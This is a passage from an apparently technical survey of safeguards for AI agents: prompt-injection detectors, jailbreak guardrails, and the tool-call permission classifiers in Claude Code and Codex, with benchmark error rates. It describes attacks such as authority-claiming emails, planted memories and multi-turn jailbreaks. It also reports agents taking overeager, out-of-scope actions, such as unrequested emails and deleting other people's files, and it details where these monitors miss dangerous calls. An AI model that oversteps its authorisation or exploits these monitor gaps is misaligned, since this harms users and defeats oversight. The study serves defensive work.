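A developer may decide to accept these misses, since an invoice assistant that stops to translate a proverb does little damage. Injections that distort the answer to the user's own question are harder to accept. Sheltron caught 87% of those, and the Qwen judge caught 1%. The judge's prompt was worded in terms of actions and tasks, and Liu can't say how much of its failure comes from that wording.

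The study's design limits how far its figures apply elsewhere. Both agent benchmarks are simulations, with records tidier than real web pages. Liu chose where to plant the attacks on τ-bench, and other detectors might have done better if he had planted them elsewhere. He left out commercial services. He also set the 1% thresholds on the same harmless items he tested with, which a developer won't be able to do. On AgentDojo, 1% is about six outputs, so a few odd records can shift the result, and the 95% interval for the Llama judge's recall runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. Attackers who adapt to a particular detector lower its recall, so scores on fixed sets of attacks, here and in the studies below, are upper bounds on recall against such attackers.

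### Emails that claim authority

Detectors that look for signs of an attack find few in an email that simply claims someone has already given permission. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tests this with 4,200 pairs of work emails, each pair identical except for one clause. In one pair, a colleague sends a draft contract. One version adds that "your email assistant has been pre-authorized to send acknowledgment emails", and the other says that an automated reply would be fine. Neither contains phrases such as "ignore all instructions".

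Both generations of Prompt Guard were run on all 8,400 emails, with the emails that claim authority counted as the attacks. Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The first Prompt Guard scored 0.43, so it rated the neutral emails as slightly more suspicious than the ones that claim authority.

This is a hard test for Prompt Guard 2, which Meta built to find explicit attempts to override instructions. The emails claiming authority may also not be attacks, since such a claim may be true. Whether a reply is wrong depends on the user's request, which neither classifier saw. The assistant shouldn't reply to either version if the user asked only for a summary, but it should reply to both if the user asked it to confirm receipt.

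Even perfect detection of these false claims of authority would have prevented few of the unauthorised replies. When the user asked only for a summary, an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. Most of its unauthorised replies were therefore overeager actions that would have happened without a false claim, and only a check on the proposed reply could have stopped them.

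### False beliefs without instructions

A planted statement can do harm even if it contains no instructions. Many assistants keep notes about the user between sessions, and one of those notes, worded like any other fact, might list a thief's account number as a printing company's.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports a small test in which a general-purpose classifier judged whether lists of an assistant's stored memories showed signs of prompt injection. It flagged all 104 lists that contained planted instructions and none of 104 ordinary ones. When the researchers left the false belief in place but removed the instructions around it, the classifier flagged only 1 list out of 5, and the other four scored below 0.1. Five lists are too few to estimate a rate, but the reason for the misses seems general, since the classifier was asked about instructions and these lists contained none.

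The classifier made the opposite mistake with legitimate instructions, flagging them as attacks. When the researchers added harmless instructions to 24 ordinary lists, such as a user's rule that the assistant should always confirm the total before ordering, it flagged all 24. They then changed the question to ask whether the instructions seemed to come from someone other than the user. False alarms fell to 4, and the classifier still caught every list with the main attack. Changing a question takes far less work than retraining a model, but they tested the new wording on the same 24 lists that had exposed the problem, so it may do less well on others.

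### Jailbreaks in the user's messages

The 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues compared nine guardrails against jailbreaks under the same conditions. They attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, with nine methods, from jailbreaks shared online to automated attacks that spread a request over several turns. They measured false alarms on 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic. The table shows recall for five guardrails in the versions that check the user's message before the model answers.

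| Guardrail | Jailbreaks shared online | One multi-turn attack | Average over nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (first version) | 43.7% | 3.3% | 29.6% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 100.0% | 0.5% | 40.3% |
| SelfDefend, direct version | 73.3% | 29.8% | 57.5% |
| WildGuard | 96.7% | 24.3% | 64.8% |
| GuardReasoner | 99.1% | 26.0% | 72.0% |

Prompt Guard caught all 1,000 jailbreaks collected from the internet but almost none of the multi-turn attacks. In a multi-turn attack, no single message has to look like a jailbreak, so a classifier that recognises familiar phrasing has little to detect. Against one multi-turn method, the model itself refused most requests, and 22.5% of attacks succeeded with Prompt Guard and 22.7% without it. Against a second method, which adjusts to the model's replies, 91% succeeded with or without Prompt Guard.

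The guardrails with high recall tended to flag more harmless prompts. SelfDefend, which asks a second language model to look for harmful parts of the message, flagged 22.1% of the harmless prompts that sound toxic. WildGuard flagged more than 10%, but a version that also read the model's reply flagged less than 5%. That version is slower because it has to wait for the reply. Most guardrails added no more than half a second of delay. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning first, was among the slowest.

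### Newer guardrails

These guardrails date from 2025 or earlier, and results from 2026 show the same trade-off in newer products. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites results in which AprielGuard caught 96% of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, a public test set, but flagged 31% of the harmless prompts. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of detectors and general-purpose models, singles out two jailbreak sets on which PIGuard and both Prompt Guard models caught less than 7% of the jailbreaks. On the same sets, Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 92% and LLM Guard caught 52%, but both flagged between 41% and 64% of the harmless prompts.

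Less than 7% is far below the 97.5% that Meta reports for Prompt Guard 2 on its private test. Prompt Guard 2 will look useless on a test set with few explicit attempts to override instructions.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports both error rates and the speed of several guard models. Its purpose is to present a competing guard, so the comparison isn't neutral. The first two columns come from the input part of its robustness test. The third comes from a set of English prompt injections with no harmless items, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%.

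| Guard model | Recall | Harmless items flagged | Recall on injections | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 82% | 4% | 83% | 97 ms |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8 billion | 61% | 7% | 85% | 243 ms |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 73% | 13% | 68% | 21 ms |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 62% | 8% | 71% | 63 ms |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 84% | 24% | 66% | 86 ms |

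Size is a poor guide to quality among these five classifiers. Qwen3Guard caught nearly as much as Llama Guard 4, which is three times as large, and raised a sixth as many false alarms. All five took much less than the one second per item that Kale and Vishwanath give for detectors based on large language models, at least when handling one request at a time.

The false-alarm rates depend on the harmless text as much as on the guard. Llama Guard 4 flagged 24% of the harmless items in this test, but *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which also presents a competing guard, reports that it flagged only 0.1% of those in a different set. A developer who saw only one of these figures could badly misjudge how often the model would flag harmless text from the product's own users.

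*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on simulated household robots. The strongest, RoboSafe, checks each of the robot's actions and let only 7% of the attacks through. But it also blocked 91% of the safe instructions, and the share of safe tasks the robots completed fell from 65% to 11%. Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading only the text of the instruction, blocked less than 3% of the safe instructions but let 40% of the attacks through.

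### How a good AUROC can hide a weak gate

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals, including a simple probe, on four open chat models and twelve families of attack. They set each threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection of instructions, then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these users' prompts, depending on the chat model.

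A threshold that is too low also inflates recall. On Llama 2, MTK appeared to catch 96.5% of the jailbreaks, averaged over the twelve families. When the threshold was reset so that about 5% of real users' prompts triggered an alarm, it caught 57.0%. With a target alarm rate of 1% on those prompts, it caught 12.5%.

This was hard to see from the AUROC, which averages over every possible threshold, including ones no developer would use, such as those that flag half of all harmless text. MTK had its highest average AUROC, 0.962, on Llama 3, yet at the 1% target it caught only 17.4% of the jailbreaks there. No detector averaged above 41.6% at that setting on any of the four models. The high AUROC of Dong and colleagues' probes likewise doesn't show how many injections they would catch at a false-alarm rate low enough for use in an agent.

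### Harmless code

Requests about code cause false alarms unusually often. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* tested the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms at their strictest settings, using 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks. Unit 42 finished the tests before March 10, 2025. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells competing products.

| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked at input | Harmless prompts blocked at input | Of those, code reviews |
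|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 1 (0.1%) | 1 |
| 2 | 91% | 6 (0.6%) | 6 |
| 3 | 92% | 131 (13.1%) | 25 |

(The first platform's figure is nearer 59% by a second count in the same article.) The harmless prompts that the first two platforms blocked were all requests to review ordinary code, such as a script for drawing charts. The third platform also blocked 95 maths questions, so its filter seems to have reacted to technical text in general. Unit 42 suggests that the filters misclassified keywords or formatting in the code as signs of an exploit.

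Software documentation also triggers false alarms in injection detectors. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of the excerpts Liu took from README files, the introductory pages of software projects. After he stripped out the tables, links and other markup, it flagged 5.6%. Two other detectors flagged every README excerpt, and he dropped them from the comparison. Coding agents routinely read files like these, so their developers should measure false alarms on real repositories before letting any detector withhold text.

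## Building a classifier for tool calls

When an agent oversteps or makes a mistake on its own, the text may contain no attack for a text classifier to detect, so a gate also needs to check the tool calls. A classifier can compare a proposed call with the list of tools, a list of dangerous actions and what the user said, then judge whether the call is valid, grounded in the request, dangerous in itself and authorised by the user.

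### Validity, danger and authorisation

A call can pass one of these tests and fail another. The table gives three invented examples for an assistant with access to a user's email.

| User's request | Proposed call | Valid and grounded? | Dangerous in itself? | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Show me this month's invoices" | Search the mailbox, with the month in a field the tool doesn't have | No | No | Yes |
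| "Delete everything in my 2019 archive for good" | Permanently delete the 2019 archive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Summarise the contract that came this morning" | Email the sender to confirm receipt | Yes | No | No |

A classifier that gives every bad call the same kind of score loses information the gate needs. The agent can correct the search by itself. The deletion should go ahead, perhaps after a confirmation, because the user explicitly asked for it. Only the email to the sender should be refused or checked with the user.

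OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automatic reviewer that judges risk and authorisation separately. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one that the user has sufficiently authorised. The email confirming receipt would probably pass because the risk is low, even though the user asked only for a summary. Vaughan (2026), in *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*, gives an example of the reviewer's output for a command that would add an account to a machine's administrators. The output lists risk as "high" and user authorisation as "low" in separate fields, with a verdict of "denied".

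### Is the call valid and grounded?

Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model that judges text against a written criterion, also has a criterion for tool calls. It covers function-calling hallucinations, which IBM defines as calls with syntax or semantic errors, given the user's query and the available tools. A syntax error breaks the tool's format, while a semantic error can occur in a well-formed call, for example when the agent invents an ID.

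The guard model receives the list of tools with their parameters, the user's request and the proposed call. As with text, it outputs "yes" or "no", and here "yes" means it found an error. In IBM's worked example, the user wants the first 15 comments on a video and gives its ID. The agent's call has the right ID and count, but it puts the ID in a field named "video_id" when the tool's field is "aweme_id", so the guard model outputs "yes".

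Ordinary software could catch that error by comparing the field names with the tool's definition, which is faster than using a model and never wrong about a name. The error matters because the tool has a default video ID, so software that ignored the unknown field would return comments on a different video without an error message. A model is more useful for semantic errors, such as a call that asks for 50 comments or changes a digit of the ID.

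Grounding is harder to judge after the agent has read something, because some values, such as the printing company's account number, appear only in tool outputs. A developer who applies this criterion to later steps of a task should therefore show the classifier the earlier outputs, though these may contain injected text.

The criterion doesn't cover other function-call risks. Deleting the 2019 archive and emailing the contract's sender are both valid calls, so they need separate checks for danger and authorisation.

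### Rules followed by a small model

Fixed rules can settle some calls almost instantly. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, describe AgentWarden, an add-on for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. It sits between the agent's software and its language model, reads each response from the model, and removes blocked calls before the software can run them. It checks a call in two steps:

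1. Rules take 0.1 milliseconds. They block every call to three tools, one that runs shell commands and two that start further agents. They also block dangerous arguments, such as the location of login keys, and familiar injection phrases.
2. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters judges the calls that pass the rules, which takes about 800 milliseconds. Calls to tools that only read or search skip this step.

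The model takes 8,000 times as long as the rules, which is a good reason to run the rules first. Sidik and Rokach fine-tuned it on 273 labelled calls from live sessions. In a test with 500 tasks, it blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write a file. They attribute these errors to a 95-to-5 imbalance between the two labels, which would leave only about 14 examples of the rarer one.

A ban on shell commands suits an assistant that summarises documents, but it would make most coding agents useless. AgentWarden also tries to prevent dangerous calls by hiding tools the agent doesn't need. It guesses the type of task from the user's first message, and for a summary it offers 4 of OpenClaw's 15 tools. If it isn't confident of the type, which happens in about 12% of sessions, it offers only read-only tools, even if the task needs others.

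Rules about tool names don't help when an attack uses a permitted tool. AgentWarden barely reduced successful injections on AgentDojo, the benchmark with simulated email and bank accounts. Sidik and Rokach explain that those attacks arrive in tool outputs, while AgentWarden governs calls. But the attacks succeed by getting the agent to make calls, so a more likely explanation is that a rule that checks which tool the agent is using can't distinguish a payment to a thief from a legitimate one.

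### Guards that judge each step

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained a guard model to judge a proposed call in the context of the task so far. The model, TS-Guard, receives the user's request, the agent's earlier reasoning and calls, the tools' results, and the new call. It writes a short analysis and then gives three labels in order:

- whether the user's request is harmful
- whether the call is linked to an attack by a third party
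- whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe

The guard was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a reward for good ones. The reward starts at 1 and drops by 1/3 for each wrong label. A guard that correctly rates a call unsafe but fails to link it to the injection behind it earns only 2/3, which encourages it to find the cause of the danger too. The training data contained about 2,200 labelled steps from agents' runs, nearly a third of them controversial. A developer has to decide whether the gate stops controversial calls, much as they would have to choose a threshold for a classifier that outputs scores.

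The labels only partly cover authorisation. Mou and colleagues trace every unsafe pattern in their data to a harmful request or an injection. When the assistant emails the contract's sender without being asked, the request is harmless and there is no attacker. Only the final safety rating could catch this overeager action, but little in the training data would teach the model to rate it unsafe.

TS-Guard's explanation has a second use, because the developer can send it back to the agent as feedback instead of ending the task.

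### Judges of whole histories

A sequence of tool calls can do harm even if each call looks acceptable. An agent might read a customer list for one part of a task and attach a file to an outside email for another, and a judge can see the problem only by comparing the two steps. *AgentDoG 1.5*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a family of models, with 0.8 billion to 8 billion parameters, for judging such sequences.

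*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) defines a history as unsafe if the agent did something unsafe at any step, and as safe if the agent read a planted instruction but ignored or refused it. For an unsafe history, the model also labels where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. If the invoice assistant pays a thief, for example, the labels might be an injected instruction, a failure to verify the account and a financial loss.

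The training histories are synthetic. A planning model takes a type of risk, a type of failure, a type of harm and a set of tools, and sketches a scenario. Another step turns the sketch into a full history in which the agent either handles the risk or fails to. Since one sketch can produce both versions, the method can create matched examples similar to the clean twins that helped text classifiers. The developers had GPT-5.4 write out the reasoning for each verdict, then kept only about 1,000 examples, those most useful for teaching a model to recognise risk.

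In live use, AgentDoG 1.5 checks the history just before the agent delivers its final reply. This can stop a bad answer from reaching the user, but by then the agent's tool calls, such as a payment, have already gone through. The design is better suited to auditing finished sessions and labelling training data. A developer could run this kind of check before every tool call, but the classifier would have to reread a growing history each time.

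### The three tiers of auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode saves its classifier for calls that simpler rules can't settle. Anthropic describes three tiers:

1. **Allowlist.** Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text, run at once. So do commands that the user has chosen to allow always.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can write and edit files in the project folder without a check, because the user can review the changes through version control.
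3. **Classifier.** Everything else goes to a language model, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files outside the project.

Each of the simpler tiers has exceptions. Auto mode suspends any rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. According to Anthropic, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026, so without this exception many dangerous calls would never reach the classifier. Edits to sensitive files inside the project also go to the classifier. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists shell start-up files, Claude Code's own settings, and the folder where the version-control program git keeps its records.

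The classifier is a general-purpose model with a long prompt, so Anthropic can change its policy by rewriting the prompt instead of retraining a model. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, and Sonnet 5 is now the default. The first of its two stages is a fast filter that outputs a single token to block or allow the call, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the filter allows the call, it runs. Otherwise, the same model receives the same prompt with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding.

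Most calls pass the fast filter, so users seldom wait for the second stage's reasoning. The second stage takes less computation than a fresh query because the software can reuse most of the first stage's computation. It removes most of the filter's false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous calls that the filter had caught.

### Block rules, trusted places and exceptions

The fixed part of the prompt tells the classifier to judge what an action does, whatever form the command takes. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the contents of the script. If the agent joins several commands, the classifier treats them as one action.

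Three further parts of the prompt set the policy, and customers can edit them. One is a list of block rules, which Anthropic sorts into four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging
- trusting things without a basis, such as running code from an unknown source
- skipping review or affecting other people's work

The list had more than 20 rules at launch. By late November 2026, the documentation listed more than 40 kinds of blocked actions, including disabling a security test and deleting shared temporary files with a wildcard.

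The second part describes the trusted environment, and the classifier treats everything else as "outside". By default, the classifier trusts the working folder and the servers that the code repository was connected to when the session began. It does not trust servers that the agent adds later. Customers describe their other trusted systems in ordinary sentences, as they would to a new engineer. Anthropic suggests that customers start with their own code-hosting account and main internal services, since this removes the most common false alarms. The classifier ignores such settings if they are in the project's own files, because otherwise anyone who contributed to the project could grant the agent new permissions.

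The third part lists exceptions for harmless actions that match a block rule, such as installing software the project already declares as a requirement. Some defaults have become looser since launch, when the block rules covered pushing directly to a project's main branch. The current defaults allow this but still block a force push, which overwrites the history on the server.

Anthropic later added hard denials, which no instruction from the user can override. The classifier now applies its rules in this order:

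1. A hard denial blocks the action, whatever the user said. The built-in one covers sending private data outside.
2. A soft denial also blocks it, unless something below overrides the block.
3. An exception can override a soft denial.
4. So can the user's explicit intent, if a message specifically describes the action the agent is about to take.

Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, and neither does "you can force-push", because it names no branch. The user has to ask for something as specific as "force-push this branch". An approval normally covers one action. If a hard denial blocks an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

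Hard denials are useful because consent is difficult to judge. In most of the missed dangerous calls that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A hard denial makes that judgement unnecessary, although it also stops a user who wants to send a file externally.

Users can also forbid actions in conversation. If someone types "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user withdraws the instruction. But the classifier relies on rereading the conversation at every check, so the instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long session to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule when a block must be guaranteed.

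### What the classifier receives

Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the tools' results and the agent's own prose. An agent about to delete files might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion or that the files were certainly its own. Such a claim may be a mistake rather than a deception, but it could still lead the classifier to allow the deletion.

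Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tools' results made the classifier worse on a test set of overeager actions, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. A classifier that saw only the calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The classifier needs the user's messages because they are the only evidence of authorisation.

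Without tool results, the classifier can't reliably tell where a value such as an account number or a job ID came from. Dangerous calls are also harder to recognize. If the agent looks up whether a repository is public, the classifier doesn't see the answer. If a delete command takes its target from a variable whose value isn't in the transcript, the classifier can't tell what the command would delete. A default rule blocks such commands until the agent writes out the full path.

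Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also gets the standing instructions in a project file called CLAUDE.md, and developers can write code that adds a note about a tool's result. These additions seem better than restoring all the tool results, since a program can report that a folder contains unsaved work without passing on any text from the files.

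The documentation describes these inputs for checks that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, though, Anthropic's servers now run the review as part of the session's ordinary model requests.

When an agent delegates a task to a subagent, the agent's instructions appear as the user's message in the subagent's transcript, so even a task the user never wanted looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the agent delegates it, while the real user's messages are still available for comparison. It checks again when the subagent finishes, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it.

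### Codex reviews only what leaves the sandbox

Codex relies first on a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent runs by default with no network access, and the operating system typically limits it to the current workspace. Actions within those limits run without review. The agent has to request permission for anything else, such as contacting a website or editing a file outside the workspace.

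Auto-review sends these requests to a second agent instead of a person. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. They keep the reviewer separate because the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which pressures it to treat approval as an obstacle. At launch, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 with low reasoning. They found that stronger models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intentions.

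The reviewer's policy covers many of the same dangers as auto mode's block rules. It targets leaks of private data, searches for passwords, broad weakening of security, and destructive actions that may be irreversible. But the two companies made opposite choices about context, as the table shows. The details about Codex come from OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
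|---|---|---|
| Calls under review | Those that the allowlist and project edits don't cover | Requests to leave the sandbox |
| User's messages | Included | Included |
| Agent's messages to the user | Left out | Included |
| Tool results | Left out | Relevant ones included |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | Left out | Left out |
| Other information | Facts from the software, standing project instructions | The reviewer can run read-only checks, but rarely does |

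Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer can trace a job ID to the lookup that produced it. The tradeoff is that the reviewer may also see text that hijacked the main agent, along with that agent's explanation of why the action is fine. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands.

The sandbox also leaves a gap, because Auto-review doesn't check actions that stay inside it. An agent tidying the workspace could delete the only copy of a credentials file without any review. Under auto mode, a shell command that deletes the file goes to the classifier, which has a rule against irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. But once the classifier approves a command, auto mode has no built-in limit on what that command can reach, although users can add a sandbox.

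### "Clean up old branches"

A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and it can exist on the user's machine, on a shared server or on both. In Anthropic's incident, the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and tried to delete them. Under the current rules, auto mode would handle the task roughly as follows:

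1. Listing the branches only reads information, so it can run without the classifier.
2. Deleting them changes the server, so the built-in allowlist doesn't apply. One of the user's own rules might. Git deletes a remote branch with a form of its "push" command, so a rule that always allows pushes could let the deletion through at this point. An optional setting prevents this by sending nearly all shell commands to the classifier.
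3. The deletion isn't an edit to a file in the project, so the second tier doesn't apply either.
4. The fast filter receives the user's four words and the delete command. Since it has instructions to err on the side of blocking, it should flag the call.
5. The reasoning stage finds that the deletion is destructive, and that the user named none of the branches. No exception fits. The request is too vague to override the block, so the classifier stops the call.

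If the user then writes, "Delete old-login and old-search on the server," that message can override the soft denial for those two branches because it names the action and its targets.

A request to delete "every server branch we merged before June" would be harder to check. The merge dates are in a tool's result, which the classifier doesn't see, so it would have only the branch names. It would have to either allow the deletion without checking the agent's selection or block a legitimate request.

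Deleting the branches requires network access, which Codex's sandbox blocks by default, so the agent has to ask to run the command outside the sandbox. If the merge dates are in the transcript, the reviewer could use them to confirm that the agent chose the right branches. Given the original vague request, the reviewer would probably deny the deletion under its policy on destructive actions. But if the user had already given the sandbox network access, the command might run without review.

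AgentWarden's rules would block the listing as well as the deletion, since both would normally use the shell tool. This protects the branches, but the user gets no help cleaning them up.

### Which checks are on by default

Auto mode was a research preview when Anthropic published its design on March 25, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it was first available to customers on Team plans, who had to switch it on. It became the default on three paid plans in August. As of late November, the current version of Claude Code starts interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, in the terminal and in the VS Code editor.

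There are exceptions. Users who chose another default can keep it, and organisations that use Anthropic's settings for health data start in manual mode. Unattended runs also start in manual mode unless the developer chooses otherwise. In those runs, a call that needs approval fails if the developer hasn't arranged a way to approve it.

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026, and by the end of that month it accounted for most of OpenAI's own use of the Codex desktop app. OpenAI also lists it among the controls on the persistent agents it runs internally. Auto-review was still optional for customers in September. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, recommends starting most tasks in the mode that asks the user for approval. Users of the desktop app have to add Auto-review to the menu in the settings and then select it.

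Other vendors offer similar modes. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* describes one that runs allowlisted commands and sends the rest to an automatic reviewer, which asks a person when it can't safely approve a command. Snowflake, a data-platform company, has an auto mode in which a classifier compares each remaining action with the user's requests and the agent's earlier actions. If the classifier fails or takes too long, the user gets the ordinary approval prompt. Snowflake's *Permission modes* warns customers not to make auto mode their only control in sensitive environments, because the classifier can make mistakes.

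## What classifiers of tool calls catch and miss

Claude Code's auto mode let through 17% of the dangerous actions in one published test and 81% in another. The second test used vaguer requests, and more than a third of its actions never reached the classifier. Error rates for other tool-call classifiers depend just as heavily on the test, so a developer needs to know what the user had asked for in the test and which calls the classifier saw.

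### Anthropic's test of auto mode

Anthropic published the design of auto mode in March 2026, with results on three sets of tool calls. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real calls from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or that were discovered afterwards, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside, many of them disguised.

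| | Harmless calls blocked (FPR) | Overeager actions missed (FNR) | Data leaks missed (FNR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous calls that the filter had flagged. These calls account for about three-fifths of the missed overeager actions and two-thirds of the missed leaks.

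The false-alarm rate is low for a single call, but if errors are independent, a session with 200 calls has about a 55% chance of at least one false block. The rate may also be higher for the calls the classifier judges. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and project edits, which skip the classifier and so can't trigger a false alarm.

The 52 overeager actions are a small sample, and people noticed all of them. Subtler, unnoticed actions could also be harder for a classifier to catch. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer the default classifier.

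In August, Anthropic reported a test of auto mode on more obvious dangers. The classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, or 89%, and let the other 116 through.

### Why it lets through actions it knows are dangerous

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted the action as approved by the user. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier counted this as permission for a force push. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that single approval as permission for later ones.

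Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The hard denials it added later avoid the problem for data leaks, but whether the classifier blocks a force push or deletion still depends on how it interprets the conversation.

*Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, suggests that auto mode is more likely to allow a tool call when the user asks for it. The study tested particular calls by instructing the agent to propose each one. When the instruction was in the system prompt, auto mode allowed some of the calls and blocked others. When the same instruction was in the user's message, it allowed all of them. Allowing a call is reasonable when the user has asked for exactly that action, but many real requests are less specific.

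### AmPermBench and the 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files or branches. Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves open exactly which targets the user means, how far the effects may reach or how risky the action is. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each one with a reference answer.

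Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope. The classifier evaluated only 160 of the 253 actions. Among those, it missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

The other 93 actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. This gap mattered most when the task was to clean up stored files, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the out-of-scope actions. The usual command was sometimes unavailable, so the agent instead edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect.

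Coverage therefore explains only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. Leaving out the unchecked edits lowers the miss rate by about 11 percentage points, from 81.0% to 70.3%. The remaining gap of about 53 points is on calls that the classifier did judge, and the difference in workload probably explains most of it. A person could recognise Anthropic's overeager actions as wrong, but in AmPermBench, whether an action is wrong often depends on a detail that the request omits. Ji and colleagues also attribute the gap to the workload and don't see their result as contradicting Anthropic's.

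### Rules that nobody had stated

In a November follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how much those omitted details matter. They ran the 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, the Qwen team's coding agent. They then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and had each product's classifier judge the same recorded actions again.

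| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, rules stated | Permitted actions blocked, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, none of the three classifiers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Codex blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the permitted ones. (The researchers had Codex ask for approval of commands inside its sandbox as well, which it doesn't do by default, so its figures don't describe the standard set-up.)

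Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the classifier approves. The reference answer permits deleting only the user's own files. Nobody could have worked out that rule from the request, though a careful person might have asked whose files the user meant.

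So AmPermBench's high miss rates mostly come from the classifier having to guess a task's limits. They are weak evidence that it can't apply limits it knows. The improved figures are a best case, though, because Yang and colleagues took the added rules from the answer key, and a real user's rules would be less complete.

Replacing each product's classifier with a stronger model from the same company didn't solve the problem. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the second-stage queries, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134 on 224 permitted actions from other tasks.

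Yang and colleagues also tested whether tool outputs help, using one checking procedure with nine models. With the original requests, adding the outputs changed the miss rate from 58% to 62%. When the request stated the rules, adding the outputs cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The difference was largest for cancelled jobs, where the command contains only a job number and the owner's name is in an earlier tool output. With the rules stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without the outputs and 4% with them. Anthropic's decision to hide tool outputs from its classifier therefore makes misses more likely when the user has set a limit that can only be checked against those outputs.

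Codex's reviewer made a different kind of mistake even when given the rules. In one run, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations for nearly all of those 16 mentioned that the action was reversible or small in scale. It blocked all 46 actions that it rated low for authorisation and high for risk. A developer who wants to stop every unauthorised action has to write a policy in which low risk can't make up for missing permission.

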